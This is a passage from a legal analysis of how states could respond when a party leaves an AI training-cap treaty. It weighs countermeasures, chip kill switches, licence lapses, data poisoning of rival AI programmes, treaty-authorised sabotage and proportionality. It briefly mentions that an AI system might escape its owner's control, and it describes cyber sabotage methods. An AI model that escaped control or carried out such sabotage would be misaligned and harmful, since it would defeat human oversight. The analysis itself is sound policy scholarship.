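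The right to life raises a different problem, because the people at risk mostly live in other countries. Druzin and colleagues rely on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which held in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant damage that activities on its territory cause to people abroad. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in 2024, in a case that six young people from Portugal brought over the greenhouse gas emissions of more than 30 countries. It ruled that the countries other than Portugal did not owe them human rights duties merely because emissions there affected Portugal. On that approach, the withdrawing state would have a duty to protect its own population from a dangerous training run, but not the population of a remaining state.

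### The training run in month 14

In the climate opinion, the wrongful act is a state's failure to take care, not the emission of greenhouse gases as such. If the customary duty extends to AI, then by the same reasoning, whether a training run is wrongful would depend on how carefully the withdrawing state prepared for it rather than on the run's size.

If the state licensed the laboratory, made it test the system for dangerous abilities, protected the model against theft, and told other governments what it was planning, the state would probably have met its duty, even if the system later caused harm. The remaining states could reply that no known precaution is adequate for systems of this kind, so reasonable care means not building them. MIRI's researchers hold roughly that view of the danger. The reply has some legal basis, because a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid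 activities that cause significant damage. But to uphold it, a court would have to accept a scientific judgement on which experts disagree. The court would also have to explain earlier practice, because the training of DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the cap. If customary law banned such runs whatever the precautions, China would have been in breach before the treaty existed.

The Commission's articles on hazardous activities do not help the remaining states either. They require a state to consult the countries at risk, but if the talks fail, the state may still go ahead as long as it takes those countries' interests into account.

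A state that took no precautions at all would be much easier to accuse. Its breach might even begin before the run, since a risk assessment has to come first, and that would give the remaining states more time to respond than a breach of the cap does. They would still have to prove the lack of care, and satellites can show them a data centre but not its safety tests. The Corfu Channel judgment offers some help, because the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence where Albania alone controlled the territory. A remaining state should therefore ask the withdrawing state about its precautions in writing. If the withdrawing state refuses to answer, it may breach the duty to consult, and a court could draw conclusions from the refusal.

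Even a proven breach might justify only a limited response. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had broken customary law by building a road along its river border with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental effects. Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm, and the Court gave it only a formal declaration of the breach. A state that disabled 100,000 chips over a missing risk assessment would go far beyond that remedy.

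The breach also limits what the remaining states could demand. Under the treaty, they could tell the withdrawing state to stop at 10^24 operations, but the duty of care would let them demand only that it assess the risks and adopt proper safeguards. Once it had done so, it could continue the run, and they would have to let the chips work again. A government that considers the training dangerous whatever the safeguards would find this a poor substitute for the cap.

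Governments' conduct supports a duty of care more strongly than a prohibition. Druzin and colleagues quote the British deputy prime minister telling the United Nations in 2023 that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and a Chinese representative describing AI technologies as "uncertain, unexplainable". Such statements help show that the danger is foreseeable, but they are not claims that any state has acted illegally. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires each party to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban, but lets that party decide. The legal scholars Corn and Jensen find that AI research is rarely a wrongful act.

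### Whether the treaty could create a custom

The cap itself might become customary law if the treaty lasted long enough. The International Court of Justice accepts that treaties can record customary rules and help to develop new ones. If enough states kept to the cap because they believed the law required it, the cap could still bind the withdrawing state after it left the treaty.

The conditions for a treaty rule to bind a non-party through general international law are demanding. In 1969 the International Court of Justice considered whether a treaty method for dividing the continental shelf had become binding on West Germany, which had not ratified the treaty. The Court looked for a rule of a general kind, wide participation that included the states whose interests were specially affected, and state practice that was extensive and virtually uniform. It found that the method did not meet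 these conditions, and it gave little weight to the conduct of the treaty's parties because they may only have been applying the treaty.

A cap on training would face the same difficulties. As long as nearly every advanced AI power belongs to the treaty, their restraint shows only that they are complying with it. If an important AI power stays outside and trains above the cap, the practice is not uniform. The exit clause is also evidence against a custom, since governments that insisted on a right to leave probably did not believe the cap would bind them after they left.

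Decisions on weapons support the same conclusion. In the Nicaragua case, the Court said that international law contains no limits on a state's armaments except those the state has accepted. Ten years later it declined to find a customary ban on the use of nuclear weapons as such, despite many treaties restricting them, largely because several powerful states still relied on nuclear deterrence. A government that values advanced AI for its armed forces would make the same argument about training. The remaining states could answer that an AI system might escape its owner's control, whereas a missile does nothing until someone launches it. That distinction supports a duty of care more than a fixed numerical limit on training.

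The treaty is therefore more likely to influence customary law by raising the standard of care. The International Court of Justice treats even non-binding standards as relevant to what due diligence requires. If the parties had assessed every large run, reported it and kept the model secure for ten years, a court might well expect the same from a state that had left. That state could then exceed the cap, but not in secret or without safeguards.

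### Which states could respond

A breach of customary law would not automatically entitle every remaining state to disable the chips. The ILC Articles distinguish between states injured by a breach and states with only a legal interest in ending it.

The cap, like a disarmament obligation, is interdependent, so breaching it in Versions B and C would probably injure every other party under Article 42(b)(ii). The obligation in Version A is not interdependent, because a government must prevent harm whether or not its neighbours are careful. The remaining states could argue that one reckless run would push everyone else to take less care too, but that political pressure would not change their legal duties.

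They would do better to show that the breach "specially affects" one of them under Article 42(b)(i). A state whose hospitals or power stations the new system had attacked would clearly qualify. Before any attack, it is hard to identify a specially affected state. If the danger is human extinction, the run threatens every state about equally, so it might not specially affect any of them.

Under Article 48, a state that a breach does not injure in either sense may still complain if the wrongdoer owed the duty to a group of states to protect a collective interest, or to the international community as a whole. Lawyers call duties of the second kind obligations *erga omnes* ("towards all"). The Gambia relied on a similar collective interest when it brought a case against Myanmar over the alleged genocide of the Rohingya, who are not Gambian citizens. In the climate opinion, the International Court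 of Justice held that all states owe one another the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, because they have a common interest in shared areas such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Human survival seems at least as common an interest, though no court has yet applied this reasoning to AI.

| Position of the responding state | Can it demand an end to the breach? | Can it claim reparation for itself? | Can it take countermeasures? |
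|---|---|---|---|
| Specially affected by the breach, or owed the duty individually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bound by an interdependent duty, such as disarmament | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owed the duty collectively, but not injured | Yes | No | Unsettled |
| Not owed the duty | No | No | No |

In Version A, most of the remaining states would be in the third row at best. They could demand better safeguards from the withdrawing state and sue it if a court had jurisdiction, but their right to disable its chips would be in doubt.

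### The dispute over collective countermeasures

The Commission left this doubt deliberately. In 2000 James Crawford, who led its work on the ILC Articles, proposed a draft of Article 54 that would have let states take countermeasures in the general interest. Governments disagreed so sharply that the Commission replaced it. The final Article 54 preserves the right of states with a collective interest to take "lawful measures" against the wrongdoer, but leaves open whether these include countermeasures. The Commission found only six instances of relevant practice, which it called "limited and rather embryonic".

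Jackson and Paddeu, in *The Countermeasures of Others* (2024), counted the positions that governments took at the United Nations in 2000 and 2001. Of the 35 states that addressed the question, six were in favour, thirteen were against and ten were cautious. The supporters were the five Nordic countries and Mongolia, which thought a small state should be able to count on collective action. The opponents included China, Brazil, Iran and Israel. China's position matters most here because it would be either a leading party to an AI treaty or the state most likely to have its chips disabled.

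The opponents mainly feared abuse and instability. Israel argued that such measures would create a parallel system for punishing serious breaches, without the coordination and balance of existing institutions, and the United Kingdom warned that they could destabilise treaty relations. These concerns apply strongly to AI, because if every state could respond to a careless training run, a government could disable a competitor's chips for commercial reasons and claim to be protecting humanity. The supporters reasonably reply that an important duty means little if only a state that has already been harmed may enforce it. When the risk is extinction, it could be too late to act once a state has been harmed.

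Scholars have gone further than governments in supporting collective countermeasures. Dawidowicz, Tams and several others argue that states have imposed enough collective sanctions to establish a customary right to take them, while Buchan is sceptical. The evidence is hard to interpret because governments rarely say whether a sanction breaks an obligation, and a sanction that breaks none is retorsion, not a countermeasure. Chatham House concludes that there is still too little evidence of a right, although support has grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. An invasion is a much clearer wrong than a failure to assess an AI system, so a state that accepted collective countermeasures against Russia would not have to accept them against a careless AI developer.

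The case law does not settle whether states other than the injured one may take countermeasures. In the Nicaragua case, the United States claimed to be acting for El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. The International Court of Justice said that Nicaragua's alleged acts could have justified proportionate countermeasures only by those three countries. Some governments and lawyers read this as a general rule against countermeasures by states that were not injured. Chatham House thinks the Court may have meant only that the United States had not met the necessary conditions in that case.

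The European Union has come closer than most to writing such a power into law. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets it take countermeasures when another country uses economic pressure to interfere in the choices of the Union or one of its members. If the pressure falls on a single member, the Union's response can look like a countermeasure on that member's behalf. The Union can reply that the pressure injures it too, because it runs a common trade policy. A training run is not economic coercion, however, and the remaining states in an AI treaty would have no such common policy to support the same argument.

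### When the injured state cannot reach the chips

The state harmed by the withdrawing state's carelessness may not be the one able to disable the chips. Suppose a system trained in month 14 shuts down a neighbour's hospitals. The neighbour is clearly injured, but only the country that designed the chips holds the key that controls them.

The neighbour might ask that country to send the stop command for it. Costa Rica has supported the idea of one state taking countermeasures at another's request, and Ireland has noted that collective measures may matter to states that lack the technology to respond alone. Jackson and Paddeu call a countermeasure taken at another state's request a "proxy countermeasure" and find no basis for it in present law. They also reject the comparison with collective self-defence, in which a state may use force to help the victim of an armed attack.

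The chip-designing country would have a stronger legal case if it gave the neighbour the means to send the command, because the neighbour would then be taking the countermeasure and the chip-designing country would only be assisting. Chatham House considers such help lawful as long as it does not otherwise breach international law. Jackson and Paddeu think that view plausible but see objections of principle, because the excuse a countermeasure gives the injured state for its own breach does not obviously extend to states that help it. In practice, few governments would hand another state a key to chips on which their own companies may also depend, so the designers would need to build a key that works only on the withdrawing state's chips and expires after use.

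## The view that disabling chips needs no countermeasure to justify it

If disabling the chips breaks no obligation, the remaining states do not need to justify it as a countermeasure, so it does not matter whether the withdrawing state has done anything wrong. Some lawyers argue that international law does not prohibit certain ways of interfering with a rival's AI development. Some treaty drafters would instead write the permission into the treaty, so that by joining, a state agrees to what the others may do if it leaves.

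### Stopping supplies and services

The simplest measures are those a state takes within its own borders. Ending chip sales, repairs or the rental of computing power is retorsion, as long as no agreement requires the state to continue. The state's motive does not matter under the Commission's commentary, which ILSA, a law students' association, reproduces. A state still in the treaty could therefore announce that it was cutting off supplies because another state had withdrawn.

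In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States had not breached the customary rule against intervention by ending its aid to Nicaragua, cutting the country's sugar quota by 90 per cent and finally banning trade. But the Court found that the trade ban broke a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries, so a remaining state would first have to check its own agreements with the withdrawing state.

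For most governments the main constraint would be world trade law. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) describes the international limits on export controls as modest. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade restricts export bans but contains a broad exception for national security. A World Trade Organization panel held, in a case about Russian restrictions on transit, that a state is not the sole judge of whether the exception applies, but it left governments wide discretion. No panel has yet ruled on export controls on AI chips.

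The United States cut off an AI service in this way in June 2026. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Rozenshtein's doubts about the order concern American law, particularly whether remote use of a model counts as an export. Users abroad lost a service that ran on the company's own servers, but nobody interfered with their machines.

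A remaining state could cut off the withdrawing state's access to rented chips just as quickly. Like an export ban, that would leave the 100,000 chips already in the country running.

### Refusing to renew a licence

Chips that need a regular licence are harder to classify. Under the multi-party licences that Scher and colleagues suggest, the remaining states could stop approving the withdrawing state's chips.

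The remaining states would have a good argument that refusing to renew the licences is retorsion. They would send nothing across the border, and an omission is wrongful only if the state had a duty to act. Any treaty duty to renew the withdrawing state's licences would end with the withdrawal, because Article 70 of the Vienna Convention releases both sides. The remaining states could stop signing licences at the end of month 12. If each licence lasted four weeks and the owners could not save up unused ones, the chips would stop in month 13, before the run in Version A began.

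The withdrawing state would answer that its companies paid for working chips, and that refusing to renew the licence is only the last step in a system that others built to control machines on its territory. The strength of this answer depends on the terms of sale. A buyer who knew that the licence could lapse has received what it paid for. If the exporting government had promised renewals for the life of the chip, it would break that promise by refusing. If it had hidden the lock, the refusal would look more like sabotage. If the buyer knew about the lock and was not promised renewals, retorsion seems the better description.

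### Sending a command into another state

A stop command is different because it changes how a machine in another country works. In its classic statement of the problem, the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice said that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Lawyers disagree about how far this applies when only a signal crosses the border.

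Corn and Jensen (2023), in *"Attacking" Big Data*, argue that a carefully designed operation to sabotage a rival state's AI development might break no rule. They consider American cyber operations against Chinese AI, mainly data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. In their summary for the Lieber Institute, *Attacking Big Data*, they say that poisoned data is unlikely to amount to a use of force, and that the rule against intervention applies only if the operation coerces the other state over something it is entitled to decide for itself. Whether it does depends on the outcome the attacker intends. They can identify no rule that makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself, just as there is none for espionage. They add that they are not advocating such an operation.

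Corn and Jensen's argument is much weaker for disabling chips. Data poisoning could slow a programme without the government knowing, but a state that switches off 100,000 chips until a government abandons a training run is trying to dictate that government's policy, which looks like coercion under Corn and Jensen's own test.

The lawful exit makes the remaining states' position worse. While the treaty was in force, the withdrawing state was not free to decide how much computing power to use in training. A valid withdrawal restored that freedom, subject only to customary law. So in Version A, the lawful withdrawal leaves the remaining states without a wrongful act to respond to, and it also strengthens the complaint that they are intervening in the withdrawing state's own affairs.

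They could reply that disabling the chips removes a capability without forcing a decision, since the government may still adopt any AI policy it likes. Kurosaki (2026) argues similarly about theft in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*. Copying a state's AI models deprives it of a valuable asset but does not compel it to change any policy, so the rule against intervention probably does not cover the theft. This defence works best for a state that disables the chips without demanding anything. It would be awkward for a government that also wanted to call the measure a countermeasure, because a countermeasure must be intended to change the other state's conduct.

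### Whether an unauthorised intrusion violates sovereignty

Even if a stop command is not coercive, it may violate the other state's sovereignty. Corn and Taylor, in *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber*, deny that this alone would make it illegal. They regard sovereignty as a principle that guides relations between states and underlies more specific rules, such as the ban on intervention, but not as a binding rule in itself. A reply, *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, cites cases in which states, tribunals and the Security Council described conduct on foreign territory as a violation of sovereignty, not as intervention or force.

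Governments are divided too. In his July 2026 survey for the website Lawfare, Kurosaki sorts them mainly by how much harm they think an intrusion must do before it becomes unlawful. They would therefore disagree about whether a stop command is lawful if the withdrawing state has not agreed to it.

| Position on sovereignty in cyberspace | Who holds it | Is the stop command unlawful? |
|---|---|---|
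| Any unauthorised access is a violation | France and the African Union, which has 55 member states | Yes, as soon as it enters the system |
| Only physical damage, loss of function or interference with government functions is a violation | Japan and most other Western-aligned states | Probably, because the chips stop working |
| No such rule has yet formed | United Kingdom | Only if it breaks another rule, such as the ban on intervention |
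| No clear commitment either way | United States | Perhaps, "in certain circumstances" |

Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the French and African position, and that AI will speed up the change. His main examples are model theft and the poisoning of training data. The victim's computers may still seem to work normally after either one, so a rule that depends on visible effects gives little protection.

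Disabling is a simpler case because its whole purpose is to cause a loss of function. The first two groups in the table would therefore usually agree that a stop command is unlawful, even though they disagree about spying. Their difference could still matter for a milder measure, such as slowing the chips for a few hours. This might fall below the threshold, since the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential study of the law on cyber operations, reports that its experts could not agree on how much loss of function is enough.

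The British and American positions are therefore the most useful to a government that wants to send the command. The United States may also be the state best able to send it, because the companies that design most AI chips are based there. But Kurosaki points out that a government that refuses to treat intrusions as violations has no clear legal basis for objecting when others intrude on its own AI infrastructure. If the United States defended a stop command with this argument, it could hardly object that the intrusion itself was a violation when another state disabled an American data centre. China has championed "cyber sovereignty" since 2015, so it would contradict itself by sending such a command without consent.

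A remaining state could instead admit that the command breaks an obligation and plead necessity under Article 25 of the ILC Articles. Necessity requires no prior wrongful act, but it requires a grave and imminent peril. Kurosaki calls the plea narrow and contested. Unless the state could show what the system trained in month 14 was likely to do, and how soon, its plea would probably fail, as Hungary's did in the Danube case.

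### What the MIRI draft would authorise

A treaty can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving permission in advance. The example treaty does not, but Article XII of the MIRI draft, on Protective Actions, does. It lets any party act on "credible evidence" that a state is conducting, or is about to conduct, activities aimed at developing or deploying artificial superintelligence in violation of the treaty. These actions can include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

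Article XII also requires Protective Actions to be necessary and proportionate. Parties should use them as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. They need not try those measures first in an emergency or time-sensitive situation, and a run that passes the cap in seven hours would surely qualify. The acting state must limit harm to civilians where practical, publish a Protective Action Statement and stop once the threat has ended. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

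The treaty's Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. *Article XII*, an online version from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, also requires the Council to report to a conference of all the parties. Either the United States or China could end up reviewing its own conduct.

Article XII applies poorly to a state that has left the treaty. It covers both parties and non-parties, but only if their activities are "in violation of" the treaty's articles, and a state that no longer has to obey those articles cannot violate them. Article XV(4) appears to solve this problem for former parties. It keeps them subject to Protective Actions if there is credible evidence of "activities aimed at ASI [artificial superintelligence] development or deployment", and it does not mention a violation. No similar provision covers states that never joined.

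Article XV(4) might still not cover the run in month 14. DeepSeek-R1's training exceeded the draft's cap, but few people would call it an attempt at superintelligence, and a run just above the cap might not be one either. The withdrawing state could therefore admit the run but deny that it was the kind of activity the paragraph describes. If negotiators want to enforce the cap after a withdrawal, they should make training above the cap the condition for acting.

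Article VII of the draft contains a more specific power. The methods for verifying how parties use their chips may include "remote deactivation capabilities", with which the Executive Council could disable chips if it cannot verify compliance, without having to prove a breach. If the withdrawing state expelled its inspectors in month 8, the Council could switch off the state's chips that day without relying on countermeasures. But Article XV(4) preserves only Article XII, so the Article VII power would end with the notice period.

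Scher and colleagues describe stronger options in their notes but leave them out of the draft. Besides the multi-party licences and mutual kill switches, they suggest keeping important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner left the treaty. The legal value of these arrangements depends on what the owner's government agreed to. A kill switch that both governments accept in writing, for use after a withdrawal, is much easier to defend than one that a chip designer installs alone.

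### How consent works after a withdrawal

Under Article 20 of the ILC Articles, a state's valid consent to an act excuses the act towards that state, to the extent that the act stays within the limits of the consent. The International Law Commission notes that states give such consent every day, for example when they let foreign aircraft cross their airspace or foreign officials investigate a crime on their territory. A state that relies on such an excuse must prove the facts that support it.

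The limits of consent would give Article XII's safeguards legal force. If the withdrawing state accepted only necessary and proportionate action against superintelligence projects, it did not consent to the shutdown of chips that run a hospital's booking system. A remaining state that shut them down would need some other justification, even if the Executive Council had approved the action.

Article 55, on special rules, gives the parties a second way to write the permission. The International Law Commission describes its articles as mostly residual, meaning they apply where states have not agreed otherwise. The parties could therefore agree that each may disable another's chips on stated evidence, without a prior wrongful act and without meeting the general conditions on countermeasures. In practice the two articles overlap, since a government that ratifies such a clause both consents to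 the disabling and accepts a special rule about it.

In Version A, the permission is useful only if it outlasts the withdrawal. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention lets a treaty provide for this, and Article XV(4) does so. The withdrawing state might object that it is now a third state, the Vienna Convention's term for a state that is not a party to the treaty. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. But Article 35 allows an obligation if the parties intend it and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. A government that ratified Article XV(4) has arguably given that acceptance, because the paragraph applies only to former parties.

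It is less certain whether the withdrawing state could revoke its consent. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that the Democratic Republic of the Congo could withdraw its consent to the presence of Ugandan troops at any time and without formalities. Some lawyers would apply the same principle to any consent to foreign action on a state's territory. But the Court did not regard the agreement the two governments had signed as the source of the Congo's consent. A state that consents in a treaty has made a binding promise and normally cannot revoke it on its own. This seems the better view for remote disabling, at least if the clause expressly applies after withdrawal. No court appears to have ruled on a comparable clause.

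A treaty that Cyprus accepted at independence in 1960 shows the danger of vague wording. In it, Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved the right to "take action" to restore the constitutional order if they could not act together. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in 1974. Cyprus denied that "action" included armed force, and governments and scholars have argued about it ever since. A clause on AI chips should specify which chips may be disabled, by what means and after what events.

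### States that never joined

A state that never joined the treaty has not accepted its obligations, so Articles 34 and 35 protect it in full. The words "whether a Party or a non-Party" in the draft's Article XII bind only the states that ratify the draft. Those states can promise not to punish one another for sabotaging a non-party's data centre, but they cannot waive the non-party's right to object. To disable its chips lawfully, they would have to rely on its breach of some other obligation, a Security Council decision, or one of the arguments that no rule forbids the disabling.

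This is a serious gap, because Scher and colleagues want the draft to work against every country that might build superintelligence. Exporters could partly close it by having a non-party's government sign an agreement to accept chips with a lock that the exporters control. The government would then have consented for those chips. A private company's purchase would not be enough, because Article 20 requires the state's consent.

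### What no clause can authorise

No treaty can override a peremptory norm, which is a rule of general international law that states recognise as allowing no exceptions. The bans on genocide and aggression are examples. *Consent Precluding State Responsibility* (2008) lists consent as one of six circumstances that can excuse a wrongful act. Under Article 26 of the ILC Articles, none of the six can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm.

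A clause that permits only remote, non-forcible disabling should pass this test. The military strikes in the draft's Article XII are much less likely to. The Lieber Institute post lists three situations in which a state may lawfully use force on another's territory: the other state consents, the Security Council authorises it, or the acting state is defending itself against an actual or imminent armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a government can invite foreign troops in, but it is far more controversial whether it can agree years in advance to let others bomb its data centres over its objections.

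The draft also invokes self-defence, stating that this may require pre-emptive action because AI threats develop so quickly. Corn and Jensen, who are otherwise willing to allow sabotage, consider it extremely unlikely that a state's AI development would amount to an imminent armed attack. The parties cannot change that by agreement, at least not for states outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. These show that governments are prepared to take such action, not that it is lawful. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

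Drafters have a practical reason to keep strikes out of the text. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when the parties conclude it, and Article 44(5) does not allow a court to save the rest by removing the offending clause. A state wanting to escape the cap could therefore argue that Article XII made the whole agreement void. A court would probably avoid that result by reading Article XII as permitting only the force that the Charter already allows. But a treaty that authorised only remote disabling would not be open to this argument.

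### The North Korean precedent

Scher and colleagues rely on the sanctions against North Korea to support the idea that a state can remain exposed after it leaves a treaty. Five days after North Korea's nuclear test of October 2006, the UN Security Council demanded in *Resolution 1718* (2006) that the country retract its withdrawal from the NPT and carry out no further tests. The resolution also banned trade with North Korea in major weapons, nuclear technology and luxury goods.

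The resolution is good evidence that a state can still face consequences after withdrawing from a treaty. But the Council imposed the sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace and lets it bind any member, not under the NPT or anything North Korea had agreed to when it joined. Paulus and Müller (2006), in *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test*, explain that the Council wrote the NPT's obligations into the resolution, so that they bound North Korea through the Charter instead of the treaty. They accept that North Korea may have been legally entitled to leave the NPT, but withdrawal could not release it from the resolution.

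Council members disagreed about whether North Korea was still a party to the NPT. In the United Nations (2006) record of the meeting, the British ambassador accused it of breaking its NPT commitments, while the Argentine ambassador described it as having withdrawn. They could vote for the same text because the Council's power, which single states do not have, did not depend on the answer. Article 59 of the ILC Articles leaves the Charter's rules untouched, but the Articles do not let a group of governments find a threat to peace and then act as if they were the Council.

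Japan's conduct that week shows what a state could do alone. Three days before the resolution, it announced that it would close its ports to North Korean ships, stop all imports from North Korea and refuse entry to most North Koreans. These measures all applied at Japan's own border and look like retorsion. Russia told the Council that sanctions by individual states did not help while the Council was working on a joint response. China opposed any use of force and objected even to inspections of North Korean cargo.

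The precedent would help the remaining states if they took their case to the Council. Under Article 41 of the Charter, the Council can order measures short of force, including the interruption of communications, and it could probably order states to disable a country's AI chips. It would not need to decide whether the exit was lawful or whether the run in month 14 broke any rule. But the order would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China are permanent members, so either could block it if it were the state that had left.

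## Proportionality and the obligations that countermeasures may not touch

In Version B, and probably in Version C, the remaining states can point to the prior wrongful act that a countermeasure requires. They are still not allowed to disable every chip they can reach. Article 51 of the ILC Articles limits the harm their response may do, and Article 50 lists obligations they must keep however serious the breach.

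### Measuring the response against the injury

Under Article 51, a countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question. The United Nations' commentary, *Article 51. Proportionality*, treats this as partly a question of how much damage each side suffers. A tribunal must also consider how serious the breach was and how important an interest the broken rule protects. The rights in question include those of the state that committed the wrongful act, and the position of other affected states may also be relevant.

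The wording is deliberately strict. An earlier draft required only that a countermeasure not be "out of proportion" to the breach. The Commission replaced this with a positive requirement because it feared that a negative one would give states too much latitude.

Some governments would also consider how much pressure it takes to make the wrongdoer comply. Chatham House attributes this view to the United States, Ireland and Japan, and finds it in Denmark's position on cyberspace and in the Tallinn Manual 2.0. On this view, a response may be more serious than the breach if nothing milder would work. Austria went further in 1992 and suggested that necessity should replace proportionality as the "true criterion".

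The choice of test could decide a dispute over chips. Suppose the run barely exceeds the cap, but the government would back down only if it lost every chip in the country. A test based on inducement would allow the remaining states to disable them all, while Article 51 probably would not. The inducement test also sets no upper limit on harm, because it permits more harm the more strongly a government resists.

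A countermeasure must aim to induce compliance under Article 49, and it must separately be commensurate with the injury suffered under Article 51. The Commission rejected the idea that a countermeasure may be as large as it needs to be to induce compliance. In 2009 a World Trade Organization arbitrator drew the same distinction between aim and size in a dispute over American cotton subsidies. Chatham House also favours keeping the two conditions separate, because merging them could legitimise excessive or punitive measures.

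Necessity can still narrow a response. In *Archer Daniels Midland v. Mexico* (2007), a tribunal held that the same soft drink tax as in *Corn Products* was disproportionate because Mexico could have put pressure on the United States without impairing the protection of investors. By the same reasoning, a remaining state that could stop the run by disabling one cluster would struggle to defend disabling all of them.

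### What tribunals have compared

The *Naulilaa* case began in October 1914, when a German official and two officers crossed from German South West Africa into Angola, a colony of Portugal, which was still neutral in the First World War. After a misunderstanding at the fort of Naulilaa, Portuguese soldiers killed all three. German troops then attacked a series of Portuguese posts. In 1928 the arbitrators held Germany responsible. They found that Portugal had committed no wrongful act, that Germany had made no prior demand, and that its six reprisals were plainly disproportionate to the one incident.

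The arbitrators left open whether a reprisal must roughly match the offence, but said that one "out of all proportion to the act motivating them" was certainly unlawful. Article 51 is stricter. Germany's attacks would be illegal today whatever their size, because they used force. The decision still matters for chips because the arbitrators weighed all six attacks together. If a remaining state disabled a cluster, froze assets and suspended flights in response to one training run, a tribunal would probably weigh their combined effect.

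The arbitration over Pan Am's change of aircraft in London shows how much leeway a tribunal may allow. The tribunal accepted the American order against Air France's flights to Los Angeles, even though it would have cost the French side rather more than Pan Am had lost.

In *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (United Nations, 1978), the majority nevertheless accepted the American measure because it did not appear "clearly disproportionate". They thought the principle at stake mattered as well as the airlines' losses, because the United States had built its air transport policy on similar agreements with many other countries. Neither government had provided enough evidence for an exact comparison, so the tribunal settled for a "very approximative appreciation". One arbitrator, Paul Reuter, accepted this method but had "serious doubts" about the result.

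A remaining state could similarly argue that one open breach of the cap threatens the whole treaty, so it may disable chips worth more than any loss it can prove. The commentary also notes that the American measure concerned the same field and the same routes as the French one. By that reasoning, disabling the chips used for the training is easier to justify than disabling a country's entire supply.

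The International Court of Justice was stricter in the Danube case. Czechoslovakia was responding to a real breach by Hungary, but the Court held its diversion of most of the river disproportionate because Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared resource and deprived Hungary of its "equitable and reasonable share". The Court also mentioned the diversion's continuing effects on the ecology of the Szigetköz, the Hungarian wetlands beside the old river bed. It did not try to put a monetary value on either side's loss.

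The withdrawing state could argue that its case is stronger than Hungary's because the chips are wholly on its own territory, whereas the river was shared. The remaining states could reply that the withdrawing state has no comparable right to a share of anything. Still, Hungary won even though it kept 10 to 20 per cent of the water, so leaving the withdrawing state with a few working chips might not make an otherwise excessive measure proportionate.

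The judgment also bears on kill switches that states build together. Hungary had agreed in 1977 that the canal would take much of the Danube's water, but as part of a project that both countries would run. The Court did not accept that this allowed Czechoslovakia to divert the river alone. Likewise, a state that helps install a switch for joint use has not agreed that one partner may use it alone, unless the treaty provides for that.

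### One cluster, every data centre or every chip

Suppose the prohibited run in Version B uses one cluster of 20,000 chips. The other 80,000 chips in the country's data centres run existing AI models for companies and public services, which the treaty allows. Suppose also that, beyond the 100,000 chips in the example, the country has imported AI chips equivalent to 20,000 H100s in small machines such as workstations and hospital scanners.

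The run would pass the cap after about 35 hours. If it continued until the exit took effect, it would reach about 84 times the cap. The comparison of possible responses below uses the rental price of 2 dollars an hour assumed earlier.

| What the remaining state disables | Capacity in H100s | Rental value lost in 30 days | Share of the loss that falls on lawful uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cluster doing the prohibited run | 20,000 | 29 million dollars | None |
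| Every chip in the data centres | 100,000 | 144 million dollars | 80 per cent |
| Every imported AI chip | 120,000 | 173 million dollars | 83 per cent |

Disabling the cluster is the easiest measure to defend, because it stops the breach and affects nothing else. Disabling every imported chip is the hardest, because going beyond the data centres does almost nothing more to enforce the cap. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, and few of the small machines outside the data centres would have even that much power. At rental prices, disabling those machines adds only about a fifth to the cost, but these prices understate the harm, since a hospital that loses a working scanner loses far more than the price of an hour's computing.

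A shutdown of all 100,000 data-centre chips is harder to judge. If the remaining state disabled only the cluster, the withdrawing state could move a saved copy of the half-trained model to the other 80,000 chips. Even a run started from scratch there would pass the cap in under nine hours. The withdrawing state could also spread the work over several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several facilities with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together.

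The remaining state would therefore be safer disabling the cluster first and extending the measure if the training run moved. If it disabled everything at once, it would need evidence that the withdrawing state was ready to move the run, such as copies of the training software already installed at other sites.

A more precise tool could avoid much of this problem. Scher and Thiergart describe limiting the data that can pass between small groups of chips, for example groups of 128. Each group could still answer users' questions, because text needs little bandwidth, but the groups could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates required for a big training run. At the speed assumed in the example, 128 chips working alone would need about 226 days to reach the cap, longer than the four months left before the exit.

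Scher and Thiergart propose these limits as a way to verify compliance. Installing them requires physical access to the data centre, so the parties would have to do it before any dispute began and include some means of activating the limits remotely. If they had, a state that shut down all 100,000 chips instead of activating the limits would find it very hard to show that its response was proportionate.

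### Weighing a catastrophe that has not happened

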